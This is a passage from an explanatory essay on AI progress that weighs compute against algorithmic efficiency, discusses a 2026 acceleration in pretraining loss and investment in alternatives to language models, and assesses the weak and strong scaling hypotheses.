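How much credit compute and algorithms each get for the same history of progress can depend on which we count first. A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms help only up to the point where there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose that A and T both rise from 1 to 10, so that capability rises from 1 to 100. If we count compute first, it raises capability from 1 to 10, and the algorithms then raise it from 10 to 100. Each multiplies capability by 10, so each gets half the credit. If we count algorithms first, they add nothing because T is still 1, and compute gets all the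 credit for the rise from 1 to 100.

Algorithms might still improve if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for different ones.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of a network's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to gain 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, with no annual gain.

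Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies largely avoid this problem by comparing each new model with a recent one. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had instead tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is small because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas Gundlach's comparison covers more than a decade of growth. Companies could show how much the choice of scale affects their estimates by publishing both figures.

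### Better algorithms also take compute

Researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and the final model's training compute doesn't include the computation used in those tests. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because the first is about training a single model, while the second is about the whole research programme that produces it.

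Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times more research compute with the same staff would make progress about 2.8 times faster. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is under half, because the company would have had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time. The exponents are assumptions rather than measurements, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

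Some engineering work, by contrast, gets counted as growth in compute. As chips become faster and training runs spread over more of them, engineers have to work hard to keep much of the new hardware from sitting idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that if they succeed, the chips run at about the same percentage of their maximum speed as before, so it looks as though the company has simply bought more computation.

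### Has the age of scaling ended?

By late 2025, Sutskever thought that the age of scaling was over and that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

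The graph is evidence against the view that pretraining was exhausted, but it is weaker evidence that scale caused the improvement, because its horizontal axis shows time, not compute. A larger training run or a better method would bend the line downward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

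*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation that combines the two. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply the research accumulated in that time and a lot of unused compute almost at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed gain, and the long-run rate is somewhere between the two slopes. Radar Digital adds that measures of overall capability did not accelerate as much as the loss did.

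The 2026 evidence therefore supports Sutskever's emphasis on research more than it supports a sharp boundary between an age of scaling and an age of research. Better methods contributed a great deal, but so did methods developers were already scaling, including pretraining.

### Bets on other designs

Several well-known researchers have raised large sums to pursue alternatives to language models. The news site Transformer describes their plans in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

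Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build world models, which are systems that learn how the world works by observing it. His preferred design predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. World Labs, founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also raised $1 billion for world models.

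Some evidence supports LeCun's concern. Researchers trained a transformer to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map of the city contained physically impossible routes. But in an earlier experiment, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed an accurate internal representation of the board. Predicting the next token can therefore produce a good model of the world, but does not always do so. The rival systems are still much less developed than language models. The head of one start-up called today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they would need far more data, and suitable video is harder to find than text.

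David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, as AlphaZero did with chess, instead of imitating human text. His plan departs from language models but not from scaling. Silver was Sutton's student, and his plan follows the bitter lesson more strictly than language models do. The company has no product yet, so its approach remains untested outside domains like games, where a program can practise easily and always detect whether it has won.

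Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, disagrees with Sutton even more. He argues that language models can only recombine what they have stored, and that inventing new concepts requires explicit symbols and rules. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million to combine language models with such symbols and rules. It reported that its system designed a strong, light and flexible material modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary Claude model and thought its design looked similar, though they did not test it. Language models also solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that they can't produce new ideas.

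The strongest argument for these projects is that people need so little experience to learn. A teenager in Florida can qualify to drive after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A large performance exponent for data would make that gap matter less, but a method that made better use of each example from the start would be valuable at any scale.

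Leading AI companies are hedging as well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach human-level AI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Investment in alternatives only shows what people expect, and none of them has yet matched language models across a wide range of tasks.

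### The weak and strong hypotheses after 2026

The weak scaling hypothesis has held up well. All three Llama generations improved steadily with compute when the recipe stayed the same, and pretraining loss was still falling in late 2026. The hypothesis doesn't require compute to be the largest source of progress, so it could still be true if efficiency gains accounted for 80% of progress.

The strong hypothesis is less well supported if it means that developers can choose a simple method once and then only scale it up. Gundlach estimates that a developer still using the methods of 2012 would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match the best methods of 2023. More recently, OpenAI's models improved more from adding RL and longer reasoning to GPT-4o's level of pretraining than from the better pretraining of GPT-4.5.

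A looser version of the claim that scale alone explains AI progress still holds. In this version, progress comes from simple, general methods that improve with scale, and researchers occasionally find a better one. The transformer and RL with answers that a computer can check are both examples of such methods. Sutton's essay supports this looser version.

None of this shows that a fixed recipe would eventually fail. To find out, a company would have to train a model from several years ago, with its original data and methods, at a far larger scale than anyone has used. No company has a commercial reason to try, because newer methods would give it a better model for the same money.
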